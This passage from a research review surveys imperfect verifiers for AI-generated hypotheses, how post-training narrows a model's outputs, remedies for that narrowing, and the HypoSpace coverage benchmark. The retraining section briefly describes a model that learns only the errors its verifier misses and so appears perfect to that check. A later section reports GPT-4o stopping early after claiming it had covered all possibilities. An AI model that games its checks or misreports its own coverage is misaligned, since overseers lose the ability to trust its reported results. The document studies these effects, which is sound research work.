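Stroebl and colleagues give a simple model of this effect, with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. About 58% of the tasks are easy, and the model solves these 87% of the time. It solves the remaining 42% only 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give the following results for tasks on which all earlier attempts failed the tests:

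| Attempt | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Wrong share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 16% |
| 2 | 26% | 19% | 42% |
| 3 | 15% | 21% | 58% |
| 4 | 13% | 22% | 62% |

If a false positive does as much harm as a correct program does good, the model should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the model should stop after one, and if it does more than about five times as much, the model should not attempt the tasks at all. Unlimited attempts raise the share of tasks for which a correct program is accepted from 56% to only 72%, even though the model would eventually write a correct program for every task.

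The experiments cover only short programs and models from 2024 or earlier. For the Code Llama models, false positives increased more slowly, so more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low. In science, the penalty for a false positive may be only the follow-up experiment that exposes it, in which case many more attempts could be worthwhile.

### What later work adds about imperfect checks

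Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, confirmed the ceiling and derived an exact formula for a single task. Let a be the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. If the system makes N attempts and submits a random accepted one, its chance of success is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The factor in brackets tends to 1 as N grows, so the limit is a/s. For the hard tasks in the example above, a is 0.13 and s is about 0.35, which gives a limit of 37%.

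Iyengar also found that stronger models' wrong programs pass fixed tests more often. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding that weaker models have lower ceilings, because the weaker models write many more wrong programs. For example, if a weak model with the 1.5% pass rate is right 10% of the time and a strong model with the 31% rate is right 90% of the time, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

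A verifier's false-positive rate can therefore rise as the generator improves, while the contamination threshold requires it to fall. For verifiers that give a score instead of a pass or fail, Iyengar found that adjusting the passing score for each generator removed the effect.

Adding votes from language-model judges has mixed results. Iyengar compared one call to a judge chosen at random from a pool of eight with a majority vote of nine such calls. The extra votes lower the ceiling on a task if they increase the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

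| | Acceptance of wrong answers | Acceptance of correct answers | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | Up 5% | Up 3% | Between −0.3 and +0.1 points |
| GPQA (science questions) | Down 25% | Up 7% | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

The judges made some of the same mistakes on the mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Generators' failures also overlap: adding a second model to the first raised success on one set of mathematics problems by 1.6 points, when the gain would have been about 5 points if the two models' failures were independent.

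A strict filter can also reduce the number of problems solved when there are few attempts. On a benchmark of real software bugs, an agent that made one attempt at each fixed 32.5%. Filtering its fixes through a language-model verifier lowered the rate to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar recommends using a small labelled trial to choose the generators, the number of attempts and the amount of checking. This method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. For an AI scientist, such a trial would need hypotheses already known to be true or false.

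### Checking intermediate steps

The ceiling applies to systems that check only finished proposals. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) analyses a verifier that learns to check each step of an argument, given that the earlier steps are correct. The paper proves that such a verifier can turn a weak generator into one that produces correct arguments with high probability.

If an argument has 20 steps and the generator gets each one right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds about once in a million tries. With a perfect check after each step, the generator can finish the argument in about 40 single-step tries. Checking each step works for proofs and calculations, but many scientific hypotheses have no intermediate steps that anyone can check separately.

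A system with unreliable intermediate checks can still succeed if it can backtrack. Jeon and Tao (2026), in *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets*, studied models that generate images or robot plans by gradually removing noise. Their method sometimes adds noise again so that the system can revisit a path it rejected too early. If the final score is exact and the steps that add and remove noise match, the finished samples follow exactly the intended distribution in the long run, even when the intermediate checks are wrong. Errors in those checks do affect how long the search takes. A laboratory could similarly use a rough simulation to decide what to try first without permanently ruling anything out.

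### Which errors survive retraining

In Rad and colleagues' model of training on unreliable rewards, the outcome depends only on whether the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. If it does, the verifier's errors only slow training, and accuracy eventually reaches the same level as with perfect rewards. If it accepts wrong answers more often, accuracy falls to zero. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on programming tasks with artificial errors in the rewards, and its accuracy rose or fell as predicted.

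By this standard, a verifier that accepts 90% of valid items and 1% of invalid ones is safe, although in NOVA it can fill an archive with errors. Rad and colleagues assume repeated attempts at the same problem, so random mistakes average out, whereas in NOVA an invalid item stays in the archive permanently once it is accepted. An archive that retested its contents and removed the items that failed would be closer to Rad and colleagues' model.

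The reassuring result also assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. A wrong answer that always passes would receive more reward than a correct one that passes 90% of the time.

According to *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), training a model on a verifier's decisions removes the errors that the verifier can detect and keeps those it can't. Suppose a model makes 100 kinds of error and the verifier misses 20 of them. If training eliminates the other 80, the verifier misses every remaining error, so the model appears perfect when the verifier checks it.

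*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds a similar limit when developers repeatedly retrain a model on its own filtered outputs. In a linear regression model, filtering improves the estimate at first, but the estimate then drifts towards the value built into the verifier. Unless the verifier is perfectly reliable, the gains level off and may reverse. Even so, after 40 rounds of retraining on images of handwritten digits, the model with filtering produced clear digits, while the one without it produced degraded images with little variety.

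Verifiers can also fail completely. *MedForge-RSI* (2026), which studies a self-improving system for detecting faked medical images, reports a five-character programming error that made the acceptance test pass every proposal for a full batch of runs. The main evaluation used different code and showed nothing unusual. The remedy was a routine check that the test still reproduced known correct answers.

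*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if a system may propose arbitrary changes to its own program, no test that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject every other change. Limiting the running time and the number of proposals makes such a test possible, but it guarantees improvement only in the score measured within those limits.

### Verifiers that improve with the generator

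If a generator gradually learns to produce errors that a fixed verifier misses, an obvious response is to keep training the verifier too. *V1* (2026) compares these approaches in two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. One learned to check solutions using its own latest attempts, and the other using attempts the original model had made before training. The first did better on every benchmark.

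Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, trained a model to generate and verify answers without giving it any correct ones. The model answers each question many times. If most answers agree, it treats the majority answer as correct and uses it to train itself to verify. If there is little agreement, it chooses among the candidate answers by verifying them. Verification beat majority voting by up to about 5 percentage points on questions with little agreement, but gave no advantage elsewhere.

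The training also rewards unusually long or short solutions to questions the model has mastered, to preserve variety. Compared with training on majority answers alone, it raised the share of problems solved in one attempt by 9.8 percentage points on average, and the share solved within 16 attempts by 18.7. Checking and breadth can therefore improve at the same time. However, a mistake the model makes consistently still looks correct, so the verifier learns to accept it.

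A related method, *CoVerRL* (2026), kept its reward accuracy above 90% during training without labelled answers. Under the contamination formula, that accuracy may be enough for problems a model often solves, but not for a search in which one proposal in 10,000 is valid and new.

A good verifier can also improve the generator's first attempts. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a generator practised revising its solutions using a trained verifier's feedback. Its first-attempt accuracy rose by about 30% in relative terms, even though ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped producing gains. The reward came from known correct answers.

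Better verifiers still accept many wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models that answered questions about medical images and then checked and revised their answers over five turns. When the first answer was wrong, the usual self-check accepted a wrong answer at some point in 88% of cases. An improved check reduced this to 43%.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of such systems, concludes that the quality of the checks limits how far a loop can improve. Like Ding and colleagues, it ranks formal proofs and running code well above a model's own assessment. Training a learned verifier alongside the generator can raise the limit, but most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where researchers can compare the verifier's decisions with known answers. Checking a verifier's decision about a new scientific hypothesis requires an experiment.

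## Experiments on how training narrows a model's outputs

In the NOVA model, retraining on accepted answers can leave a generator stuck giving only a few of them. Experiments on real language models show a similar loss of variety. In one open model family, post-training removed about two-thirds of the variety in the answers, including some errors but also some correct answers that the base model could give.

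### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, gave prompts from 15 tasks to 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The tasks included summaries, programs, mathematics problems, stories and contested questions of value. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, converted each answer to a vector representing its meaning, and averaged the distances between pairs. The table shows how each training stage changed this semantic diversity, as a percentage of the base model's level.

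| | Reasoning model | Instruction model | Reinforcement learning alone (six models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 | Not used |
| Preference optimisation | −4 | −23 | Not used |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Share kept | 38% | 34% | 93% |

The trained models still varied their wording. On story prompts, the reasoning model's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Across all tasks, 16 answers from the base model amounted to about 3.4 distinct ones by the Vendi score, compared with about 1.8 for the fully trained models. Quality also improved. A language-model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

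The models trained with reinforcement learning alone probably kept their variety partly because training had changed them so little. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the reasoning model.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning model's answers are similar because it reasons at length before answering. Suppressing the reasoning did not bring back variety on most tasks, and accuracy on the mathematics tasks fell by 18% to 32%. The narrowing is therefore in the trained weights, so a user can't undo it by asking for a direct answer.

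### Errors removed and correct answers lost

A model that stops making mistakes will produce less varied answers even if it keeps every correct one. To separate this effect from the loss of correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. Suppose training lowers overall diversity from 0.30 to 0.10, and diversity among correct answers from 0.20 to 0.10. The overall drop is 0.20 and the drop among correct answers is 0.10, so half of the narrowing is a loss of correct answers.

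| Task | Share of the lost diversity that remains when only correct answers count |
|---|---|
| Following formatting instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Basic programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Basic programming (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

The low figures for code may understate the loss of diversity. The reasoning model's correct HumanEval programs were quite similar to one another when compared by structure instead of by meaning vectors.

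This loss makes extra attempts less useful. On HumanEval, the reasoning model solved 87.7% of the problems in one attempt and the instruction model 81.2%. With 16 attempts, the reasoning model solved 95.7% and the instruction model 98.2%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to the school mathematics problems raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points, but the reasoning model's by only 0.4, because its 16 answers were nearly identical. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, taking the most common answer lowered every model's accuracy. Agreement among many samples from one model is therefore weak evidence that a hypothesis is true.

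### Fine-tuning copies the variety of its data

The reasoning model lost most of its diversity while learning from worked solutions written by only two other models. The instruction model started from that narrowed version, and fine-tuning on data from more sources restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. The two datasets also differ in other ways, such as whether they include reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources. Preference optimisation then removed much of what the instruction model had regained, and both models ended with similar levels of diversity.

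Other training recipes reduce variety at other stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved diversity but preference optimisation reduced it. After preference optimisation, all of a model's answers had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the TruthfulQA questions. The paper also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story pattern, a lighthouse and a character called Elias, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

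Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that instruction tuning narrows the outputs of larger models more than those of smaller ones. They asked base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for stories, and used a language model to label each story's setting, genre, main character and other features. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models mostly wrote less varied ones. This is probably because larger models fit the fine-tuning data more closely. In the experiments, variety fell as the fit improved and as the researchers added more examples of the same kind.

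If fine-tuning copies the variety of its data, it should also be able to increase a model's variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* using the *collision ratio*, which is how often two of a model's answers to the same prompt match, divided by how often answers match between two of the people it should imitate. For example, if people split 80 to 20 between two answers, two random people agree 68% of the time, so the human rate is 68%.

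| Model's split | Two model answers agree | Collision ratio | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 5 | 90.5% | 1.33 | Too narrow |
| 80 to 20 | 68% | 1 | Same as people |
| 60 to 40 | 52% | 0.76 | Too diverse |

Before fine-tuning, three of four instruction-tuned models had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on three large opinion surveys. On programming problems, where the measure was the structural similarity of programs, the four models had ratios between 0.74 and 1.64. Those with ratios below 1 were more diverse than human programmers. Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it.

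Skobelev and colleagues also show why fine-tuning on a small dataset can leave a model too narrow or too broad. Random variation between training runs makes a model too narrow on average. Its systematic error can make it narrower or broader, depending on whether the model starts out favouring the answers that people favour. In experiments on artificial languages with known probabilities, some models were too narrow and others too broad. The square root of the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, limits the gap between the model's breadth and the data's, so the gap must close as the model approaches the data's true distribution.

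Matching the variety of people's answers is the right goal for simulating a survey but a modest one for discovery. A model that proposed each hypothesis as often as it appears in the literature would mostly propose popular ones.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that preference data narrow a model because people like text that feels familiar. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness scores from a dataset in which raters had scored correctness and overall helpfulness separately. Within these pairs, raters tended to give a higher helpfulness score to the answer with the higher probability under a base model. The paper calls this preference *typicality bias*.

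It models the raters' reward as

true quality + α × log(base probability),

and estimates α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. Suppose developers train a model on this reward with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. The best possible result is then

new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × e^(true quality ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Only the first factor affects the odds between equally good answers. If the base model gives two equally good hypotheses odds of 4 to 1 and α equals β, then γ is 2 and the odds become 16 to 1. Halving the sampling temperature would have the same effect. A weaker penalty makes γ larger and the outputs narrower.

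The evidence for the bias is a correlation, and clarity may explain part of it. Raters may prefer the clearer of two answers with the same correctness score, and clear writing may also be more probable under a base model. The estimate of α also uses the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so one cannot simply insert 0.57 to predict how narrow a given model will become. The bias also cannot explain losses of breadth in training where no rater compares answers, such as reinforcement learning with a fixed rule for rewards.

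### What reinforcement learning aims at

For that kind of training, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked what a model would look like if the training worked perfectly. The standard objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. At the optimum, the odds between any two answers are

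base odds × e^(difference in reward ÷ β).

Small differences in reward therefore have huge effects. If the base model gives two answers the same probability and one has a reward 0.1 higher, then with a commonly used β of 0.001 that answer becomes about 10^43 times as likely as the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, under the penalty, every answer the base model could give keeps a probability above zero. It concludes that this prevents mode collapse, but in practice an answer 10^43 times less likely than another will never appear.

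When all correct answers earn the same reward, as in most mathematics training, their odds relative to each other stay as they were in the base model, whatever the value of β. Suppose a base model gives correct answer X a probability of 8%, correct answer Y 0.08%, and errors the rest. Ideal training with a weak penalty removes the errors and leaves X at about 99% and Y at about 1%. The outputs look collapsed, and weakening the penalty further won't raise Y's share, but Y is about twelve times as likely to appear as it was before training. In this case the objective preserves the base model's imbalance without adding to it, so it can't alone explain why trained models lose correct answers.

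Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, attribute the loss of diversity to chance. They simulated a model with 300 possible responses, including two equally likely groups of 20 correct ones, and updated it on 8, 16 or 32 samples at a time. One group happened to appear more often, the update made it more likely, and the groups' probabilities diverged. With unlimited samples, they would have stayed equal. In 92% of 900 further runs, some with groups of unequal size, one group was expected to appear less than once per update at some point within 1,000 steps. Only 2.6% of those groups recovered over the next 200 updates.

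Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the loss would happen even without chance. In their analysis, the size of the update for an outcome is its current probability times its *advantage*, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The more common of two equally good outcomes therefore gains probability faster. They trained a model to move around a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The model reached both destinations early in training, but by the end almost every attempt went to the one with 35 paths.

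The two analyses of the objective disagree about the penalty. Sinha and colleagues say it only slows the collapse, while the formula from GX-Chen and colleagues implies that perfect training would stop at a fixed balance. Real training is not guaranteed to stop there, because it uses small samples and often omits the penalty, as the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3's reasoning model did.

### Similar answers from different models

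A laboratory that consults several models may still get a narrow range of answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found highly similar outputs from aligned models across many families and sizes, according to Karouzos and colleagues. If developers pretrain on much of the same text and raters everywhere prefer typical answers, the formula for typicality bias implies that separate models would move towards the same popular answers. Models fine-tuned on solutions from the same few teacher models would also become more alike, because they inherit the same habits.

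The overlap between models is only partial. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* notes that the most frequent names differ between models, such as Elara for Google's Gemma and Elias for some others. In an example from *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model continued a solution begun by a small Gemma model. Over the first few steps, its next-token predictions were much less certain than when it continued its own solution. A second model therefore adds some breadth, but less than an independent model would, as Iyengar found when combining models on mathematics problems.

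### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

Yue and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained models solved more problems in one attempt, but the base models solved more when both had enough attempts. They concluded that the training mainly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce.

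Two 2026 studies show the same trend. Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's success rate by 3.9 percentage points with one attempt but by only 1.2 with eight. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues found a crossover in two larger models on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table gives the share of problems solved. The hybrid mixes the base and trained models.

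| | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, hybrid | 27.2% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 72.5% |

At each step, the hybrid runs both models on the text so far. If their most likely next tokens differ, which happens about 4% of the time, the hybrid uses the trained model's token. Otherwise it samples from the base model. These replacements recovered about 90% of the 4-billion-parameter model's gain in single-attempt accuracy. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the trained model's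 self-checking, made the base model worse.

At 256 attempts, the smaller hybrid solved 6.1 percentage points more problems than the trained model (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). It solved 5.9 points more than the base model, but this difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 10.7). Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer gave no such benefit, solving 61.45% of problems. The hybrid takes more computing per attempt because both models run at every token.

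These results make the crossover weaker evidence that reinforcement learning adds nothing. The trained model's decisions are valuable when the base model generates the rest of the text, even though the trained model's own coverage is no better than the base model's. Zhang, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't prove that training created new reasoning.

The crossover is an uncertain measure of ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems in 256 attempts. The 4-billion-parameter base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 for the trained model, so it had more chances to be right by luck. Yue and colleagues also analysed the reasoning paths, which are a better guide to ability than final answers alone.

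Other researchers argue that such training does extend what a model can do. Liu and colleagues (2025) make this case in *ProRL* for training that continues much longer than usual, and Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that models learn new skills by combining old ones. The earlier example of a 20-step argument shows why combining could matter. A model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts. Training that raises the success rate per step to 90% would raise the overall rate to 12%. In one sense this training added nothing, because the base model could already produce the solution in principle. But the ability is effectively new for a laboratory limited to 100 attempts, because the base model would almost certainly fail in all of them.

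The dispute matters most for systems that can check many attempts. At 16 attempts, the trained models still led their base models by 8 to 11 points, and the base models drew level only somewhere between 128 and 256 attempts. These figures suggest that a laboratory that can test ten hypotheses would do better with the trained model, while a system that can check thousands of candidate proofs has more to gain from the base model's variety.

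These experiments don't establish what happens in the largest models. The AIME results above come from models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the replay experiments below use models with up to 1.5 billion. Springer and colleagues' results on models with up to 72 billion parameters suggest that the loss of variety could be worse in larger models, but those results concern stories and instruction tuning. Each mathematics problem also has only one correct answer, so losing a way to solve it matters less than losing a hypothesis would.

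### What the remedies cost

Rewarding variety directly can sharply reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning objective that includes a bonus for diverse correct responses. After training with it, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.99 out of 1 for variety of equations but solved only 5% of the problems in one attempt, down from 21% before training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model showed no similar drop. The table compares more careful remedies.

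| Remedy | Effect on breadth | Effect on accuracy or quality | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying forgotten solutions (Li and colleagues, 1.5 billion parameters) | Recovers about 43% of the semantic diversity that standard training removes | 41.2% solved in one attempt, compared with 37.9% after standard training | 128 answers per training problem in advance |
| Dividing rewards by frequency (Sinha and colleagues) | 7,371 different high-scoring molecules, compared with 5,695 | None visible, since the count excludes low-scoring molecules | Outcomes that software can recognise as the same |
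| Anchoring on annotations (Springer and colleagues, 2.5 billion parameters) | Closes about 85% of the gap to the base model on stories | Quality similar to standard fine-tuning | Annotated pretraining data |
| Mixing models token by token (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters) | 67.5% solved in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% | 19.0% solved in one attempt, compared with 19.8% | Two models running at once |
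| Asking for several answers with probabilities (Zhang, Yu and colleagues) | 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity in creative writing | No loss of factual accuracy found | Only a different prompt |

**Replay** uses stored correct solutions from the starting model. Li and colleagues kept up to three dissimilar solutions for each problem. During reinforcement learning, they retrained the model on a stored solution only if that solution had become less likely than it was at the start. Replaying all the stored solutions throughout training preserved slightly more variety, but accuracy was about the same as with standard training. The method can restore only what the starting model could already do, so it doesn't help with problems that model never solved.

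**Diversity-aware rewards** give some correct answers a higher reward than others. GX-Chen and colleagues add a bonus for correct answers that the base model rarely gives, so that all correct answers are equally likely at the optimum. In the earlier example, Y is 100 times less likely than X under the base model. With β at 0.01, the bonus for Y is 0.01 × ln 100, or about 0.05 on top of a reward of 1. They report that this improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules.

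Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often the outcome appeared in the current batch. In the molecule test, molecules qualified if their computed score for binding and ease of synthesis passed a threshold. Under a stricter threshold, the method raised the number of qualifying molecules from 418 to 1,580. On three reasoning tasks with many valid answers, it found about three to six times as many of those answers as standard training did. The method is harder to apply to hypotheses in free text, because two wordings of one idea would count as two rare outcomes and earn two large rewards.

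**Annotation anchoring** separates the choice of topic from the writing. Springer and colleagues put a short description of the topic, domain and entities before each pretraining document. During fine-tuning, the model learns to write a good response to a given description, but the training doesn't change how it chooses descriptions. When answering, the model first generates a description and then a response that fits it. A developer has to adopt the method before pretraining. The reported tests cover stories and open-ended chat, so the method's effect on the accuracy of scientific proposals is unknown.

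Researchers can also **mix models** during training. Shen and colleagues had a small model from another family write the opening steps of a solution for about a fifth of the training prompts, and the main model learned to finish them. The benefit over standard training grew with the number of attempts. With openings from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, single-attempt accuracy stayed close to the standard level, although the unfamiliar openings lowered the average reward during training.

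**Asking for several answers with their probabilities** is the simplest remedy. A model asked for a joke is most likely to give one particular joke, but if it is asked for five jokes with their probabilities, even its most likely reply contains several. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that the method recovered about 67% of the base model's diversity, and that more capable models benefited more. Very long lists lowered the quality of the answers.

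Raising the temperature is a poor way to restore lost variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts for which every option should be equally likely, and more than 94% of calls returned the same one. On some prompts, the odds favoured one option by more than a million to one. A temperature of 2 would reduce those odds only to about 1,100 to 1. The models could still describe the right distribution, so a program can get the probabilities from the model and make the random draw itself.

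Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used cannot fix the loss of variety on their own, but the change they tested was suppressing the model's reasoning. Springer and colleagues provide stronger evidence for that conclusion. When they asked instruction-tuned models for several different stories at once, variety increased but remained below that of the base models.

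## Benchmarks that score hypotheses for correctness and coverage

Most benchmarks for AI in science use questions with one accepted answer and record whether the model gives it. System A from the opening example would beat system B by 100% to 12% on such a benchmark, even though A's coverage is much narrower. Some newer benchmarks reward variety, but most of these rely on human raters or a language model to judge it, and without a complete list of the correct answers nobody can say how many are missing. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using problems so small that a computer can list every explanation that fits the data.

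### A problem with 27 explanations

In one HypoSpace task, the model sees a 3 × 3 board from directly above, with blocks visible on three of the squares, and has to propose how the blocks are arranged. Blocks cannot float, and each stack can be one, two or three blocks high, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrangements fit the view. For example, the stacks could have heights of 1, 1 and 1, or 3, 1 and 2. An arrangement with a block on a fourth square would contradict the view, and one with a gap beneath a block would break the rule against floating.

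The model makes as many proposals as there are valid explanations, here 27, and a program computes three scores:

- **Validity** is the share of proposals that fit the observations.
- **Uniqueness** is the share of proposals that differ from every earlier one, whether or not they are valid.
- **Recovery** is the number of different valid proposals divided by the number of valid explanations. It measures coverage.

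Suppose 25 of the 27 proposals are valid, but only 20 of those are distinct, and the two invalid proposals differ from each other. Validity is then 25/27 (93%), uniqueness 22/27 (81%) and recovery 20/27 (74%).

HypoSpace has two other kinds of task. In one, the model sees which parts of a network respond when an experimenter disturbs a single part, and proposes causal diagrams of the network. In the other, it sees which parents and offspring have a trait, and proposes logical formulas that would produce the pattern.

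### Results by model and by number of explanations

The table gives validity and then recovery at the hardest standard level of each task.

| | Causal diagrams | Blocks | Logical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% / 99% | 100% / 99% | 65% / 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% / 99% | 100% / 95% | 52% / 47% |
| Grok 4 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 41% / 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98% / 80% | 99% / 85% | 41% / 36% |
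| Claude Opus 4 | 59% / 51% | 62% / 49% | 37% / 24% |
| GPT-4o | 73% / 7% | 19% / 14% | 68% / 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% / 2% | 11% / 6% | 67% / 11% |

On the logical formulas, GPT-4o had slightly higher validity than GPT-5 but less than a third of GPT-5's recovery. A benchmark that scored single answers would have ranked GPT-4o first.

Three models scored almost perfectly on the first two tasks, so Chen and colleagues gave them larger problems. Every proposal was still valid, but recovery fell.

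| | Causal diagrams, 160 explanations | Blocks, 125 explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 65% |
| Grok 4 | 58% | 79% |

All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to mode collapse, assuming that a generator draws each proposal independently from a fixed distribution. If 95% of its probability is on 10 of 160 explanations, then 160 draws produce at most 18 different ones on average. But the models' draws were not independent, because the prompt included their earlier proposals. Without such a record, even a generator that gave all 160 explanations the same probability would find only about 63% of them in 160 draws, because some would repeat by chance. Four of the six results in the table are clearly above 63%. The results on the larger problems therefore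 don't show that the models strongly favour a few explanations. They may mostly show that a model fails to keep track of a long list of its own proposals, and a program that rejects repeats and prompts the model again could correct some of that.

### Which explanations the models miss

The gaps in the logical task are more systematic. At the hardest level, no model recovered any of the valid formulas with four or five operators, though GPT-5 recovered 68% of the shorter ones. In a separate test with a single observation and 40 valid formulas, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 and Grok 4 found 22. GPT-4o stopped after finding 9, and the reason given in its output was that it had covered the possibilities.

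Part of this shortfall comes from how the benchmark counts explanations. Two yes-or-no inputs allow only 16 different rules, and a single observation leaves eight of them possible. The 40 formulas are therefore different ways of writing at most eight rules. For example, "both parents have the trait" and "neither parent lacks the trait" make the same prediction for every pair of parents, yet count as two explanations. Chen and colleagues treat them as different mechanisms, which is reasonable if each formula stands for a different arrangement of genes. But a model that gave only the shortest formula for each rule would leave out most of the list, even though its formulas would cover every prediction the full list makes.

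Simple remedies did not reliably improve recovery. Neither changing the temperature between 0.2 and 1 nor tripling the number of proposals had a consistent effect. Asking separately for formulas of each length raised recovery for four models and lowered it for three, including DeepSeek-R1, which fell from 26% to 6%. This method also divided the proposals among lengths according to how many valid formulas of each length exist, which a scientist working on an open problem wouldn't know.

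Listing every explanation is possible only for small problems. There are about 3.8 million causal diagrams for six variables and about 4 × 10^18 for ten. HypoSpace also fixes in advance the form an explanation can take, and it checks proposals perfectly and without effort. Its one test on real data used the survival of yeast after experimenters disabled one or two of six genes. GPT-5 and Grok 4 recovered every explanation, two other models recovered 86%, and three produced nothing valid. Every score was a multiple of one-seventh, so the full list probably contained only seven explanations.

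### Inferring a mechanism from data

A scientist usually has to explain a large, untidy dataset in words. Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, built 300 tasks that ask an AI agent to do this, based on papers in 14 fields. For each task, they took a mechanism from a paper, such as molecules gradually blocking the surface of a catalyst, and turned it into equations. They then used the equations to compute what would have happened under the conditions recorded in an unrelated real dataset. The agent received some of the results, with neutral labels that made the original paper harder to recognise, and wrote a hypothesis.

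Two correct descriptions of a mechanism may share few words, so the benchmark scores a hypothesis by its predictions. A separate language model reads only the hypothesis and a series of comparisons, each between two unseen conditions. For each comparison, it predicts whether the outcome rises, falls or stays the same, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

| Hypothesis from | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
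|---|---|---|
| The true mechanism, with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| The true mechanism, in words only | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 49.3% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 43.8% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7% | 28.8% |
| A mismatched mechanism | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| No hypothesis | 16.7% | 16.8% |

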